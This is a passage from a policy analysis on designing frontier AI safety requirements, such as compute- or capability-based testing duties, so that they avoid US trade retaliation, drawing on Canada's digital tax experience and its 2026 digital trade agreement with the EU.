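Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, says it is difficult to write digital rules that Washington won't call discriminatory, because so many of the largest companies are American (Karadeglija (2026), in *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks*). This is a little easier for frontier AI, because Chinese organisations released more of the frontier models in the 2025 sample described earlier than American ones did. A requirement based on computing power or measured capabilities would therefore apply to many companies from both countries. It should also apply to any domestic developer that reaches the threshold, and it should raise no revenue. A levy on AI companies with reductions for good behaviour, like the one sketched earlier for Australia, would be much more likely to provoke a tariff than a simple testing requirement.

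Governments need to word trade deals as carefully as the law itself. Korea's promise to avoid "unnecessary barriers" has no obvious limit, and an American official could apply it to a compulsory safety test or even to the duty to appoint a local representative. A government that signs such a clause should ask for an explicit exception for AI safety and check what the exception allows the other side to do. Canada has an exemption for culture in its trade agreement with the United States, but Verheul points out that the Americans can retaliate automatically if Canada uses it.

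If ministers decide to give something up, they should get something in return first. Canada announced the end of its tax and its levy before it had a deal, and then had nothing left to offer on either. It could instead have suspended collection for six months, with the payments falling due again if the talks failed. Suspension suits safety duties less well, because a test protects nobody while it is suspended, but a government could offer to postpone the fines while keeping the duty to report.

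Verheul also thinks Canada would be stronger if it teamed up with allies that have similar interests. Allies can make it harder for the US to single out one country, and can agree beforehand that none of them will drop the rule in return for a better tariff than the others. But having many allies will not by itself deter the US, which put its forced labour tariffs on more than 60 countries at once.

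Canada has begun to look for such partners. In October 2026 it concluded its first standalone digital trade agreement, with the EU. The text will probably stay private for months, and Geist (2026), in *Canada’s First Digital Trade Agreement*, expects it to follow the EU's earlier agreements. The agreement can't replace the American market for Canadian cars and steel. Ministers who plan to regulate AI developers would also need money ready for the exporters that a tariff would hit. A Section 301 case should normally give them several months to arrange it.
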